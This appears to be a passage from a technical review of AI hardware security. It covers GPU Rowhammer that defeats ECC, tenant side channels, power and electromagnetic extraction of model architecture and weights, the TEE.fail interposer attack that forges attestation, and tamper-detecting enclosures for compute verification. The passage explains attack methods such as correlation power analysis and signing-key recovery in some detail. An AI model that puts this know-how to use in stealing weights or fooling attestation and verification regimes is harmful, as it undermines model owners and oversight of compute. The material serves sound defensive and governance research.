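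ECC still stopped all of these attacks, because they produced too few flips to put two or three close together. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that gets past ECC by producing more flips. As a defence against hammering, memory chips sample which rows a program opens most and refresh the rows beside them. Attackers hide the rows they are hammering among decoys, and earlier GPU attacks opened both about equally often. The researchers found that the GDDR6 chips probably apply their defence only about once in every 72 refresh intervals. They could therefore open the hammered rows several times in each of five intervals, with decoys in between, and fill a sixth with decoys alone.

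The new pattern caused 72,000 to 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on the four cards tested, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. It caused about 114,000 per gigabyte on the A6000, compared with 16 in the 2025 attack. With ECC off, the time needed to take over the host from an A6000 fell from about 22 hours to about one minute.

The team then switched on ECC, which it could do only on the A6000. Hammering four banks of memory produced 94 errors, about one an hour, that the card detected but could not repair. Each of these errors ends every job on the card and forces a reset, so a tenant could use them to keep the card out of service.

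These errors can also allow a takeover of the host. The GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting an error, long enough for an attacker to use a corrupted page table to gain full control of the host if the IOMMU was off. In one other error, three bits flipped. The GPU processed this as a single-bit error, corrected it wrongly and kept running, which allowed a takeover even with the IOMMU on.

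ECC is still worth having on these cards because it lengthened the attacker's preparation from about a minute to four days, though it uses 6.25 per cent of the memory and slows work by up to 10 per cent. Administrators can also watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors during those four days, although the researchers found that the card's error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

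Lin and colleagues reported the flaw to NVIDIA and the largest cloud companies in April 2026, and NVIDIA published a security notice in August. OSG (2026), a consortium for research computing, passed the guidance on to its members and noted that the flaw had no CVE number, the usual public identifier for a vulnerability.

So far, the danger has been proven only for owners and renters of workstation cards. Large AI clusters mostly use accelerators with stacked high-bandwidth memory (HBM), like the A100, and neither the 2025 nor the 2026 Toronto tests produced bit flips on HBM cards. But attacks on the A6000 became about 7,000 times more productive in little more than a year, so the absence of flips on HBM cards may partly reflect how little effort has gone into attacking them.

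### What separation removes and what it costs

The attacks differ in how much hardware a customer has to have alone before they stop working.

| Attack | What the spy and victim share | Separation that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Delays at each switch between customers | A GPU that takes turns | Own GPU |
| Delays in moving memory pages | Counters and driver | Own GPU with its own driver; in practice, own server |
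| NVLink delays and counters | Links between GPUs | Own group of linked GPUs |
| Power gating, measured on the machine | A CPU core | Own core |
| Rowhammer against another customer's data on the card | GPU memory | Own GPU |
| Rowhammer against the host | The server | Own server |

A GPU partition is the cheapest option, but it does not reliably stop any of the attacks in the table. Reserving a whole server for one customer stops all of them except the one on NVLink, which can extend beyond the server. None of these experiments covered the InfiniBand and Ethernet networks between racks, where customers also compete for switches. Only a separate network would rule out that contention.

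The share of hardware left idle depends on how well the customer's job fits the unit. A job that needs a quarter of a GPU leaves 75 per cent of it idle if nobody else may use the rest. The next table gives the idle share for larger jobs in NVIDIA's GB200 design, assuming the customer's needs are constant.

| GPUs the customer needs | Whole servers (4 GPUs each) | Whole racks (72 GPUs each) | Whole scalable units (576 GPUs each) |
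|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% idle | 99% idle | 99.8% idle |
| 100 | 0% | 31% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 1% | 13% |

A company that trains large models can therefore have its own racks and leave almost none of the hardware idle. A customer who needs one GPU would have to pay for 72 to get the same protection. Cloud providers will probably keep sharing hardware among small customers, who are also the least able to check which other workloads run on it.

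Operators can recover some of the lost capacity by renting a whole server to one customer after another, as long as they clean it properly between customers. Proper cleaning sometimes requires more than erasing the memory. The GH200's read counters, for example, keep their values after a program ends and reset only when a new program starts on an otherwise idle GPU. After a successful Rowhammer attack on the host, the operator would also have to assume that the attacker had left software behind.

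### What remains on single-tenant hardware

A customer with a dedicated server shares it with no other customer, but may still run code on it that nobody has fully checked. The Rowhammer attack on the ECC-protected A6000 assumed such a single-tenant machine, on which an ordinary program gained full control of the host. A company that lets outside users or AI agents run their own code on its servers has to isolate them from each other even if it owns every machine.

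Users who only send requests over the network can also measure response times. In the North Carolina State experiments, the transformer's response time differed by about 500,000 clock cycles, or a quarter of a millisecond, between training examples and other inputs. On the team's local network, random variation in response times was only about 30,000 cycles. A distant user would face more variation and need more measurements to average it out. Someone watching the network traffic might not need to send any requests, because the timing of replies to other users can leak the same information.

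Dedicated hardware doesn't prevent leaks between users who share the same model. Some services store their calculations for a prompt and reuse them when the same text arrives again, so a fast reply can reveal that somebody has sent that text before. The service could keep a separate store for each user, but it would then repeat more work. It could also make every request take equally long, but this can require much more computation. Kalyanapu and colleagues calculate that a model which normally uses two of its 16 experts would take up to eight times as long if it always ran them all.

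The operator of a rented data centre can observe more than either group. It controls the host's operating system, so it can time the shared parts of the machine directly. The researchers could measure the AMX delays from the host even when the victim ran inside an SGX enclave, Intel's protected area for confidential computing. The operator can also measure the server's power use and radio emissions, regardless of how many customers use the server.

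## Recovering a model from power use and electromagnetic emissions

An attacker who can measure a chip's power use or electromagnetic field doesn't need to run a program on it. Researchers have used such measurements to work out the structure of neural networks, recover some of their weights and, on one small computer, read the words a language model was producing. They could recover structure from several metres away, but they nearly always needed a sensor within millimetres of the circuit to recover weights, and they worked on devices much smaller than a data-centre accelerator.

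### Why power depends on the data

A digital chip represents each bit as a high or low voltage. To change a bit, the chip has to charge or discharge a tiny piece of circuitry. This takes much more current than keeping the bit's value, and the changing current produces an electromagnetic field. The power a chip draws at any moment therefore depends partly on how many bits are changing, which depends on the numbers it is processing.

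Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, divide the total into four parts:

P(total) = P(data) + P(operation) + P(constant) + P(noise)

The part of the signal that depends on the operation differs between, say, a large matrix multiplication and a simple addition, and attackers can use it to work out a model's structure. To recover weights, they need the part that depends on the data being processed.

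On large GPUs, the data-dependent part of power use can be substantial. In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022) ran the same matrix multiplication on an NVIDIA A100 with different numbers in the matrices, and power use varied by up to 67 per cent. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a later team found changes of nearly 40 per cent on an A100 and repeated some of its experiments on the newer H100. Data-centre accelerators therefore leak some information about their data. But the 67 per cent figure came from comparing matrices filled with fixed values to matrices filled with random ones, each with about 268 million entries, and a single weight has a far smaller effect.

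### Testing guesses by correlation

Correlation power analysis, a kind of attack first developed to steal keys from encryption chips, finds a weight by testing guesses. The attacker records the chip's power use while it multiplies the secret weight by many known inputs. For each possible weight, the attacker calculates how many bits should have changed for each input, and keeps the weight whose calculated changes best match the recordings. The same method works with recordings of the chip's electromagnetic field.

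Pearson's correlation coefficient, *r*, measures the match:

r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²]

Here hᵢ is the predicted number of changed bits for input *i*, pᵢ is the measured power, and h̄ and p̄ are their averages. The result is 1 if h and p rise and fall in exact proportion and near 0 if they are unrelated.

Suppose the secret weight is 3 and the chip stores the product of the weight and each input in a register (a tiny memory inside the processor) that starts at zero. The number of bits that change is then the number of 1s in the product. For an input of 5, the product is 15, or 1111 in binary, so four bits change. The table compares four guesses at the weight with invented power measurements that include a little noise.

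| | Input 1 | Input 3 | Input 5 | Input 7 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured power | 12.1 | 11.8 | 14.2 | 12.9 | |
| Bits changed if the weight is 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.30 |
| Bits changed if the weight is 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.99 |
| Bits changed if the weight is 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | −0.11 |
| Bits changed if the weight is 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.99 |

The attacker can rule out 1 and 5 but can't tell 3 from 6, because doubling a number only shifts its binary digits by one place. Brosch and colleagues found that the first multiplication is a poor target for this reason. The attacker can usually tell 3 and 6 apart at the next step, when the network adds another product of a weight and an input to the running total in the register. If the first input is 1 and the next product is also 1, a total of 3 becomes 4 (011 becomes 100), which changes three bits, while a total of 6 becomes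 7 (110 becomes 111), which changes one.

These running totals, or partial sums, also reduce the number of guesses an attacker needs. An attacker who can observe each partial sum can find nine 8-bit weights one after another with 9 × 256 = 2,304 guesses, whereas one who could observe only the final total would have to test 256⁹ combinations, or about 5 × 10²¹.

Real correlations are usually much lower than 0.99 because most of a chip's activity is unrelated to the weight in question. The number of measurements needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.01 requires about 100 times as many measurements as one of 0.1.

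### Recovering the structure

Attackers can recover a model's architecture, which includes the number, type and size of its layers, without measuring the part of the power use that depends on the data. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) placed a $3 magnetic sensor within a few millimetres of a GPU's power cable. Each type of operation produced a recognisable signal, which dropped sharply between operations. From a single query, they could reconstruct the full architecture of networks as large as ResNet101, an image classifier with 101 layers. The attacker needed to know the size of the inputs and own a similar GPU to practise on. The values being processed made no visible difference to the signal, so this sensor could not have recovered weights.

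More sensitive equipment allows attacks from further away. *Peering Inside the Black Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues) describes ModelSpy, an attack that recovers a model's complete architecture from several metres away, even through walls. Nanowerk's *Single antenna can steal AI model blueprints through walls* (2026) gives a range of up to six metres, with an antenna small enough to hide in a bag.

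Some attackers need no equipment because ordinary users can read an NVIDIA GPU's power use and temperature from its own sensors. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) collected these readings seven times a second for two minutes on an A40, a data-centre GPU. They assumed the attacker and the victim rent different parts of one GPU, whose sensors measure the whole card even when software divides it. On average, their classifier identified a language model's family, out of four, 89 per cent of the time, and it did about as well when another job was running on the card.

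Within a family, the classifier identified the number of layers or attention heads (parallel units inside each layer) with 100 per cent accuracy. The test conditions favoured the classifier, because one of the two families contained only two models and the other only four, and the researchers let the GPU cool to 28°C before each recording. The method recognises configurations from its training data, so it would be less useful against a secret design that resembles none of them.

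Built-in sensors are also much too slow to isolate a weight. *FinGraV* (2024), a study of power measurement on an AMD GPU, reports that each reading averages power over one millisecond. A chip running at 2 gigahertz completes two million clock cycles in that time.

A stolen architecture has some value to a competitor and helps with other attacks, even though it is not a working model. Chaudhuri and colleagues used the leaked details to build stand-ins for two image classifiers, then altered pictures until the stand-ins misclassified them. The original classifiers also misclassified the altered pictures more than 93 per cent of the time on average.

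### Recovering weights and words

*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to extract weights from a GPU through a physical side channel. It used two of NVIDIA's Jetson boards, small computers for devices such as robots and cameras. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with *BarraCUDA*, extended the attack to Tensor Cores, the circuits that do most of the matrix multiplication in modern GPUs. It also tried to detect from a distance the weights of a language model on a desktop card. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues, 2026) tried to recover a language model's output instead of its weights. A measurement in the table is a recording of one run of the calculation.

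| Experiment | Device | Position of the sensor | Measurements | What the team recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BarraCUDA | Jetson Nano | Beside the chip, heatsink removed | Up to 20 million | 9,564 parameters from two layers |
| BarraCUDA | Jetson Orin Nano | Beside the chip, heatsink removed | Up to 3 million | 316 weights from one layer |
| Kraken, close range | Jetson Orin Nano | On the bare chip | Typically 100,000 to 300,000 | All 288 weights of one layer |
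| Kraken, long range | RTX 4090 | 100 cm away, behind glass | 2 million | One weight; two others narrowed down |
| Alhalawani and colleagues | Raspberry Pi 5 | Under the circuit board, below the processor | One per word, after about 85,000 for training | Words from a list of 50, with 97 per cent accuracy |

In the BarraCUDA experiments, recording took ten days on the older Jetson and one day on the newer one. The analysis took five or six minutes per weight. The researchers needed an identical board to practise on, knowledge of the network's architecture and a large number of known inputs. They recovered a small fraction of the millions of parameters in EfficientNet-B0, the image classifier they targeted.

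Horvath and colleagues could not recover weights from the later layers on the newer board because those layers add four products at a time. An attacker must then guess four 8-bit weights together, which means 4.3 billion combinations instead of 256. They concluded that extracting the full model was beyond their computing resources but not beyond those of a well-funded company or state. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and recommended that users prevent physical access.

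Tensor Cores perform even more multiplications at once. Kraken, by Horvath and colleagues, used this parallelism, which might otherwise have made the attack harder. The circuits multiply the same weight by 16 different inputs at once, so the team predicted the combined activity of all 16 products instead of treating 15 as noise. They also combined data from several moments at which the chip used the same weight. For one weight, this reduced the measurements needed to about 10,000. The attack still depended on choosing the inputs, because the team set three of every four to zero to expose one weight at a time.

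The long-range experiment was much less conclusive. It targeted Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. The researchers assumed they already knew seven neighbouring weights and looked for the eighth among 5,106 plausible values. They tried this in three parts of the model's first layer. The correct value ranked first in one, fifth in another and twelfth in the third.

Without the seven known weights, the attacker would have to search about 22 trillion combinations for each weight and would also need to hold the other inputs constant. A language model's user cannot hold inputs constant, because the user chooses only the words and the model converts each word into a fixed list of numbers. The team says the result has limited practical use, but their recordings clearly showed how many tokens the model had produced.

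The Raspberry Pi attack needed far fewer recordings of the victim because it aimed to recover words rather than the weights of the model, again Llama 3.2 1B, which were already public. After training their attack on a device of the same type, the researchers could identify a word from a single recording. For words missing from the training set, the correct token was among the top 100 of the model's 128,256 candidates 67 per cent of the time. The researchers could also recover the general meaning of users' prompts.

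Alhalawani and colleagues made the task easier by fixing the processor's speed and having the model produce one fixed word followed by the target word. Even so, their results matter for privacy. An attacker who wants weights can record the same calculation millions of times, but the model may process private text only once.

### From a few weights to a whole model

Nobody has yet published the extraction of a whole modern network from a GPU's power use or electromagnetic emissions. According to the blog Computer Architecture Today, researchers have recovered both the architecture and weights of simple networks on small devices, while attacks in shared clouds have mostly revealed architecture.

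Recording time need not grow with the number of weights, because each run of a model uses many weights and one set of recordings can expose all of those near the sensor. Analysis is a bigger obstacle. At BarraCUDA's rate of five minutes per 8-bit weight, analysing a model with 70 billion parameters would take one desktop GPU about 5.8 billion hours, or almost 200 million if Kraken's improvements made the analysis 30 times faster. Both estimates assume that the attacker can test one weight at a time, which the long-range experiment suggests would be difficult with a language model.

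However, an attacker may not need all the weights. Many companies adapt a public model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small additional set. Horvath and colleagues point out that a thief who has the public model needs only the additional weights. At five minutes per weight, recovering a million of them would take about 83,000 hours on one GPU, or three and a half days on 1,000 GPUs. Small private adaptations are therefore more exposed than large models trained from scratch.

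### Would these attacks work on a rack of accelerators?

None of the weight experiments used a data-centre accelerator, and their results may not carry over, mainly because large chips do so much at once. Brosch and colleagues tested the effect of parallelism by varying the number of multipliers running at the same time on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. They measured the whole chip's power use 100,000 times. With eight or more multipliers, some wrong guesses matched the measurements better than any correct one. In simulations without electrical noise, the limit was about 15 multipliers.

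All the multipliers in this experiment received the same input and differed only in their weights, so their activity rose and fell together. In the simulations, the correlation for the correct weight never fell much below 0.4, but other guesses correlated just as strongly. More measurements would not resolve this ambiguity because it does not come from random noise.

When the multipliers process unrelated inputs, however, their activity acts as random noise, which an attacker can reduce by taking more measurements. If *N* multipliers contribute equally and independently, the correlation for a correct guess is 1/√*N*, or 0.01 for 10,000 multipliers. The number of measurements needed grows roughly in proportion to *N*, which makes the attack much harder but does not rule it out for someone with months of access. A service that uses the same weights all day lets an attacker collect many measurements.

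Brosch and colleagues conclude that on highly parallel chips an attacker needs a sensor small enough to pick up emissions from only a few multipliers. The close-range Kraken experiment succeeded with such a sensor on a GPU with eight streaming multiprocessors, the blocks into which NVIDIA divides its processing circuits. Large data-centre GPUs have more than 100. In BarraCUDA, Horvath and colleagues expect that an attacker could search each block for a useful signal and, for a very large model, record several blocks at once with more probes. This would cost more, but they see no fundamental reason why it should fail.

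Getting a probe close enough is also difficult, because a metal cold plate covers each accelerator in a liquid-cooled rack and the chip would quickly overheat without it. Horvath and colleagues warn that removing the heatsink from even a desktop card could damage the card or make it shut down. A large model is also spread across many accelerators, so an attacker would have to repeat the work on each one. But BarraCUDA got its results with the sensor between small capacitors in the power circuit rather than on the chip, and that spot might be accessible beside a cold plate. The operator of a rented data centre could also take a server out of service and build another cooling system for it.

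The attacker would also have difficulty knowing the inputs. A commercial service processes requests from many customers together, and an outsider knows only their own. The other customers' requests would add noise, and Kraken's method of summing products that share a weight would work only for the products the attacker could predict. An attacker with exclusive use of a stolen or rented copy of the system would not have this problem.

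Weights are somewhat harder to recover during training because they change at every step, so an attacker cannot average thousands of recordings of the same calculation. The weights stay fixed only once the model is in use.

The case is different for architecture and the general type of work, where the parallelism of a cluster may even help the attacker. The accelerators in a large training run tend to start and stop together, so their power changes add up. The A40 results already come from a data-centre card, although only a single one. A hall full of similar machines would add interference, making it harder for someone with an antenna to pick out one job among several, but this would be less of an obstacle if the whole hall worked on the same job.

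Remote theft of a frontier model's weights through these emissions therefore looks very unlikely with the methods published so far. An attack by someone who can open the server is harder to rule out. The typical number of measurements fell from millions in BarraCUDA to a few hundred thousand or fewer in Kraken, even though Kraken's target ran at a higher speed. Nobody has published an attack on a larger chip, perhaps partly because of the proprietary designs that IAPS blames for the shortage of independent research. An attacker who can open the server would probably do better to look for the encryption key that protects the weights.

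### What distance, separate power and restricted sensors remove

Distance is the most effective protection for weights. It rules out the close-range attacks on the Jetson boards and the Raspberry Pi, which required a sensor right next to the electronics. At longer range, the signal from weights weakens quickly. In the RTX 4090 experiment, a million measurements at 25 centimetres without glass gave better results than two million at a metre through glass. A locked cage with a few metres of clear space around it would probably be enough against the published attacks on weights. If ModelSpy's six-metre range also held in a data centre, the operator would need a larger distance or metal shielding to hide the architecture. Distance does not protect against technicians who work inside the cage.

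A dedicated power supply prevents a neighbouring customer from measuring a pod's consumption through shared equipment. Such measurements are coarse anyway, because a meter on the supply of one of NVIDIA's scalable units shows the total for 576 GPUs, and the electronics between the chips and the meter smooth out fast changes. Brosch and colleagues had to run their FPGA at 1 megahertz because at higher speeds the capacitors on its supply line blurred successive clock cycles. GPUs run more than 1,000 times faster. A building's power meter is therefore very unlikely to reveal individual weights, but it can easily show when a training run starts and ends. Whoever runs the dedicated supply can still see those times unless filters or energy storage smooth the pod's demand.

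Restricting access to built-in sensors defeats the attack in Energon, the cheapest in this section. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend that GPU makers reserve power and temperature readings for administrators and send other users only a warning when a card overheats. NVIDIA replied that operators should disable these readings for sensitive uses, including confidential computing and partitioned GPUs. But operators need the readings to manage cooling and find faults, and a verifier may want them as evidence of what a cluster is doing, so anyone with administrator access could still misuse them. An attacker with a separate probe or antenna would not need them.

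The operator has to rely on changes to the calculation itself to defend against people who have access to the hardware. One option is shuffling, in which the chip performs its multiplications in a random order so that recordings no longer line up. Another is masking, which mixes random numbers into the calculation so that the attacker cannot predict which bits will change. Masking offers stronger guarantees, but it requires a large supply of random numbers and major changes to the hardware. Shuffling has lower overhead, but it works only if the chip does not already perform all the multiplications at once. Horvath and colleagues warn that such measures slow the calculation down, which makes them hard to justify on accelerators that companies buy for their speed.

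## Attacks on opened hardware and tamper-detecting enclosures

Someone who has opened a server can connect equipment to the wires that carry its data, instead of inferring secrets from stray signals. Chip makers encrypt much of this data, but in 2025 researchers got past the encryption on current server processors with less than $1,000 of equipment. An operator can keep such attackers out by guarding the building. If the operator is the suspect, the hardware needs its own protection, such as an enclosure that shows signs of tampering or responds to it by disabling the chip inside.

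### What confidential computing protects

Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or a network cable, but a processor has to decrypt the data before computing on it. Confidential computing addresses this by running the workload in a secure enclave, which the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains that one company can then run the chip while another controls the data being processed.

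NVIDIA extended confidential computing from CPUs to GPUs with its Hopper generation, which Gu, Stephen and colleagues studied in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025). A Hopper GPU such as the H100 can encrypt the data it exchanges with the CPU, so a customer can run a private model on a rented GPU without exposing the weights to the operator's software. The customer doesn't have to change any programs. But *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect, so customers largely have to trust NVIDIA's claims about its security.

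The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) notes that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs rely on the CPU's enclave to isolate their memory and check their code. Someone who defeats the CPU's enclave can therefore undermine the GPU's protection too.

### How attestation works

Before sending a model to a rented machine, the customer needs evidence that its protections are on. Attestation provides this as a signed statement from the chip. With an Intel CPU and an NVIDIA GPU, it works roughly like this:

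1. Each manufacturer puts a secret key in its chip and certifies the matching public key.
2. When the customer's software starts, the CPU computes a hash of it, which would reveal any change.
3. The customer sends a random number for the chips to include in their reports, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
4. The CPU signs its report with an attestation key. That key carries a signature made with a second key, the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), which in turn has a certificate from Intel.
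5. The GPU signs a separate report about itself.
6. The customer checks the signatures and the hash, then sends the key that decrypts the model.

Customers originally had to use two different services to check the two reports, and Intel now offers a combined check with NVIDIA.

A verifier could use attestation to learn what a prover's machines have been doing. In *Part II* of a study of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that are developing signed records of how a model was trained, which an auditor could compare with the developer's claims. Petrie and Aarne thought this might be good enough for domestic regulation, but probably not against a sophisticated actor with unrestricted access to the hardware. TEE.fail, published six months later, made attacks that use physical access to the hardware much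 cheaper.

### TEE.fail

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues describe an interposer, a small device that fits between a memory module and its motherboard slot. They used it to record the signals between the CPU and its DDR5 memory, the type in current servers. They built it with tweezers, simple soldering irons and second-hand parts. Earlier researchers had estimated that such a setup would cost about $170,000.

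The signals were encrypted deterministically, so the same data written to the same location always produced the same ciphertext. The researchers couldn't decrypt the memory directly, but they could recognise when a value appeared again. This was enough to recover the PCK, the key the CPU uses to sign attestation keys.

Each signature also uses a new secret number, *k*. If *d* is the private key, *h* is the hash of the signed message, and *r* and *s* are the two published parts of the signature, then

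d = (s × k − h) / r

where all the arithmetic is modulo a known number. Anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can therefore calculate the private key. The signing software processes *k* a few bits at a time, and for each group of bits it reads an entry from a table in memory. The researchers recorded the ciphertext of every entry as the software filled the table, then matched the later reads against these recordings. With a table of 16 entries, for example, each match would reveal 4 bits, and 64 matches would reveal a 256-bit *k*.

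The interposer could observe only one of the server's 16 or more memory channels, so the researchers changed the operating system to place the relevant data on that channel. They also forced the CPU to fetch the data from memory instead of its cache. An attacker needs physical access and control of the operating system, and the operator of a data centre already has both.

With the PCK, the researchers could create their own attestation keys and sign a false report about any software. The key came from a machine with Intel's fully trusted "UpToDate" status, so the forged reports looked genuine. The researchers also extracted a signing key from a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors, despite a new feature that hides ciphertext from the operator's software. They took an application's private key directly from an Intel enclave as well, so better protection for attestation keys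 alone would not be enough.

Chuang and colleagues defeated NVIDIA's attestation without extracting a key from a GPU. According to the news article *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, the GPU's report does not identify the virtual machine that is using it, so an attacker can combine a forged CPU report with a genuine GPU report from another computer. The researchers did this with two applications, which passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any enclave protection.

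A prover could use the same trick to show a verifier attestations for an approved program while running a different one.

### The vendors' replies

Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. Intel had said the same of Wiretap and Battering RAM, two earlier interposer attacks on servers with older DDR4 memory. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning any mitigation. Petrie and Aarne had noted before the TEE.fail attack that NVIDIA did not claim protection against sophisticated physical tampering either.

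The exclusion partly reflects an engineering trade-off. Intel's earlier enclaves on personal computers covered at most 512 megabytes and did not use deterministic encryption. Server enclaves have to cover up to a terabyte, and Chuang and colleagues report that manufacturers gave up some protections to reach that size. Vendors also expect servers to sit in guarded data centres, where the operator keeps attackers away from the memory slots. Intel told the researchers it could not change the memory encryption on existing CPUs with an update.

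Schneier objects that secure enclaves are supposed to protect against attackers with physical access. This criticism is fair when customers buy confidential computing because they distrust the operator. These attacks matter much less to a customer who trusts a large cloud company but fears hackers and other tenants. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post, points out that a random attacker cannot walk into a Google data centre and attach an interposer. But it also says the attack takes only 15 minutes, and an insider might be able to find that much time.

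Some services now check that a CPU is in a known cloud facility, or accept only specific CPUs known to be in secure places. This helps customers who trust the building's owner, but it does little for a verifier, who cannot rely on the prover's guards.

### Encrypting the whole rack

Large models run on many accelerators, so protecting one GPU and its CPU is not enough. NVIDIA says its Vera Rubin racks extend confidential computing across the CPUs, the GPUs and the NVLink connections between them. Someone who tapped an NVLink cable in such a rack should therefore see only ciphertext.

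The computing power this encryption needs depends on how much data moves. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take about 3 per cent of the chip's computing power, and encrypting all traffic between the chip and its high-bandwidth memory about 11 per cent. They recommend dedicated encryption circuits, which would also leak less information through timing and power use.

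TEE.fail exploited a weakness in the CPU's memory, which encrypted links would not fix. Chuang and colleagues tested Intel and AMD processors, so their results do not show whether NVIDIA's Vera CPU has a similar problem. Thiergart and colleagues mention a research design, Ascend-CC, that avoids relying on the CPU by letting the accelerator control access to its own memory.

The accelerator still has to decrypt data to compute with them, so Thiergart and colleagues require tamper protection wherever confidential data exist in readable form, including the computing cores and the accelerator's memory. Protecting only the small circuit that stores the keys would not satisfy their draft. Each organisation may choose its method of protection based on its own risk assessment, but Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current commercial accelerators do not meet the draft's requirements.

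### Detecting a break-in

A tamper-evident device shows signs that someone has opened it. *Evaluating Precursor's Hardware Security*, an article about a secure handheld computer, gives the example of a "warranty void if removed" sticker over a screw. A tamper-responding device also acts on the intrusion, for instance by erasing its keys. Most of the methods in the table can serve either purpose.

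| Method | What changes during a break-in | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Seal | The seal breaks or no longer matches its record | Someone has to inspect it, and a skilled attacker may replace it |
| Conductive mesh in the enclosure wall | The mesh's electrical resistance or capacitance | The circuit that checks it needs constant power |
| Radio waves inside the enclosure | The pattern of reflections | The cited prototype had detected only metal probes |
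| Sensors for lasers, radiation, temperature and voltage | A reading outside the normal range | Ordinary faults can look like attacks |
| Physically unclonable function (PUF) | A secret key that depends on the enclosure's exact physical properties | Reading it can take seconds, so a fast attack may finish first |

A mesh is a long, thin conductor that winds back and forth through the enclosure's walls. A drill that cuts the conductor or presses two sections together changes the measurement. Petrie and Aarne suggest using several independent sensors, each able to trigger the tamper response, so that an attacker cannot defeat the system by disabling just one.

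A physical unclonable function (PUF) measures the small random differences that manufacturing leaves in every object and turns them into a key, which the device does not have to store permanently. If the measurements come from a mesh in the enclosure wall, cutting the wall destroys the key, and the device needs no battery for this. The device must still handle the key as ordinary data while using it, and an attacker could try to probe the circuits then. Designers can reduce this risk by placing the circuits where nobody can reach them without breaking the enclosure.

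A seal can also rely on random features. MIRI suggests embedding a verifier's electronics in clear resin that contains reflective particles. The verifier would record the particles' positions and compare them at a later inspection. This could reveal tampering that happened after the resin set, but not changes made to the device during manufacture.

Detecting a probe in a laboratory does not prove that a product is secure. Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor reviewed attacks on circuit boards in *SoK* and complained that research on detecting them rarely discusses implementation errors or whole-system design. An attacker may not need to get past a tamper-detecting mesh if they can feed normal-looking readings to the circuit that monitors it.

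The best commercial examples are the small modules that protect cryptographic keys. Petrie and Aarne found four on sale with the top rating under FIPS 140, a US government standard for such modules. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM product. The makers, IBM and Private Machines, publish little about their defences, so it is hard to judge how well the devices would withstand an attack by a state.

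### From alarm to response

Erasing data and keys is enough to protect secrets, but an attacker could still alter the accelerator afterwards and put it back into service. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose that each accelerator also send a frequent "all OK" signal, so that its owner can investigate a missing signal before using the accelerator again.

The accelerator would still work, so stopping an attacker from using it requires permanently damaging it. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do this. A charged capacitor could send a destructive voltage through the chip, which would require only simple additions to existing hardware. Thousands or millions of antifuses, tiny connections that a high voltage closes permanently, could make the chip's circuits unusable, but the manufacturer would have to include them in the design. A thin layer of nanothermite, a material that burns very hot,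 could destroy the chip's surface, though this is more experimental.

If an accelerator needed its PUF key to decrypt its firmware, losing the key could disable the chip without physically damaging it. But someone who obtained an unencrypted copy of the firmware could load it onto every accelerator of that type, and a single employee of the manufacturer could leak such a copy.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of independent "security blocks" into each accelerator to check for a valid, digitally signed licence. The design does not rely on detecting an intruder. An attacker would have to defeat a very large number of these tiny circuits, which are spread across the chip. The blocks use standard components, but manufacturers could add them only to new chips.

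### The Secure Enclosure

The flexHEG proposal pairs an accelerator with a Guarantee Processor, which monitors it and tests whether its use meets agreed rules. A tamper-detecting Secure Enclosure surrounds both to prevent the owner from disconnecting the processor or feeding it false data. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) already included the enclosure in the design.

Petrie and Aarne argue that a tamper-evident enclosure is enough for verifying past work. Suppose a company says that it trained no model above an agreed size last year, and supports this with records signed by its Guarantee Processors. If inspectors find the enclosures intact, they can rely on the records. If they find many enclosures open, the records may be false, and the inspectors can treat the damage as a possible violation. A company that wants to avoid getting caught therefore has good reason not to tamper.

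A promise about future use holds only if a tamper response disables the accelerators before anyone can remove the controls. A government might promise that its accelerators will never train a model above the limit, then openly leave the agreement a year later. It would no longer care about broken seals, so it could cut open the enclosures, remove the Guarantee Processors and use the accelerators as it liked.

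The enclosure could surround anything from one chip to a whole building. A larger enclosure is quicker to design because it does not have to fit a particular accelerator, but a single successful break-in exposes more hardware, and the enclosure contains more parts that can fail. The table combines the GB200 layout with a rate of one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, which *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimated using data from a Meta training run.

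| Enclosure around | GPUs inside | Average time between failures | Enclosures to open for 10,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU | 1 | 5.7 years | 10,000 |
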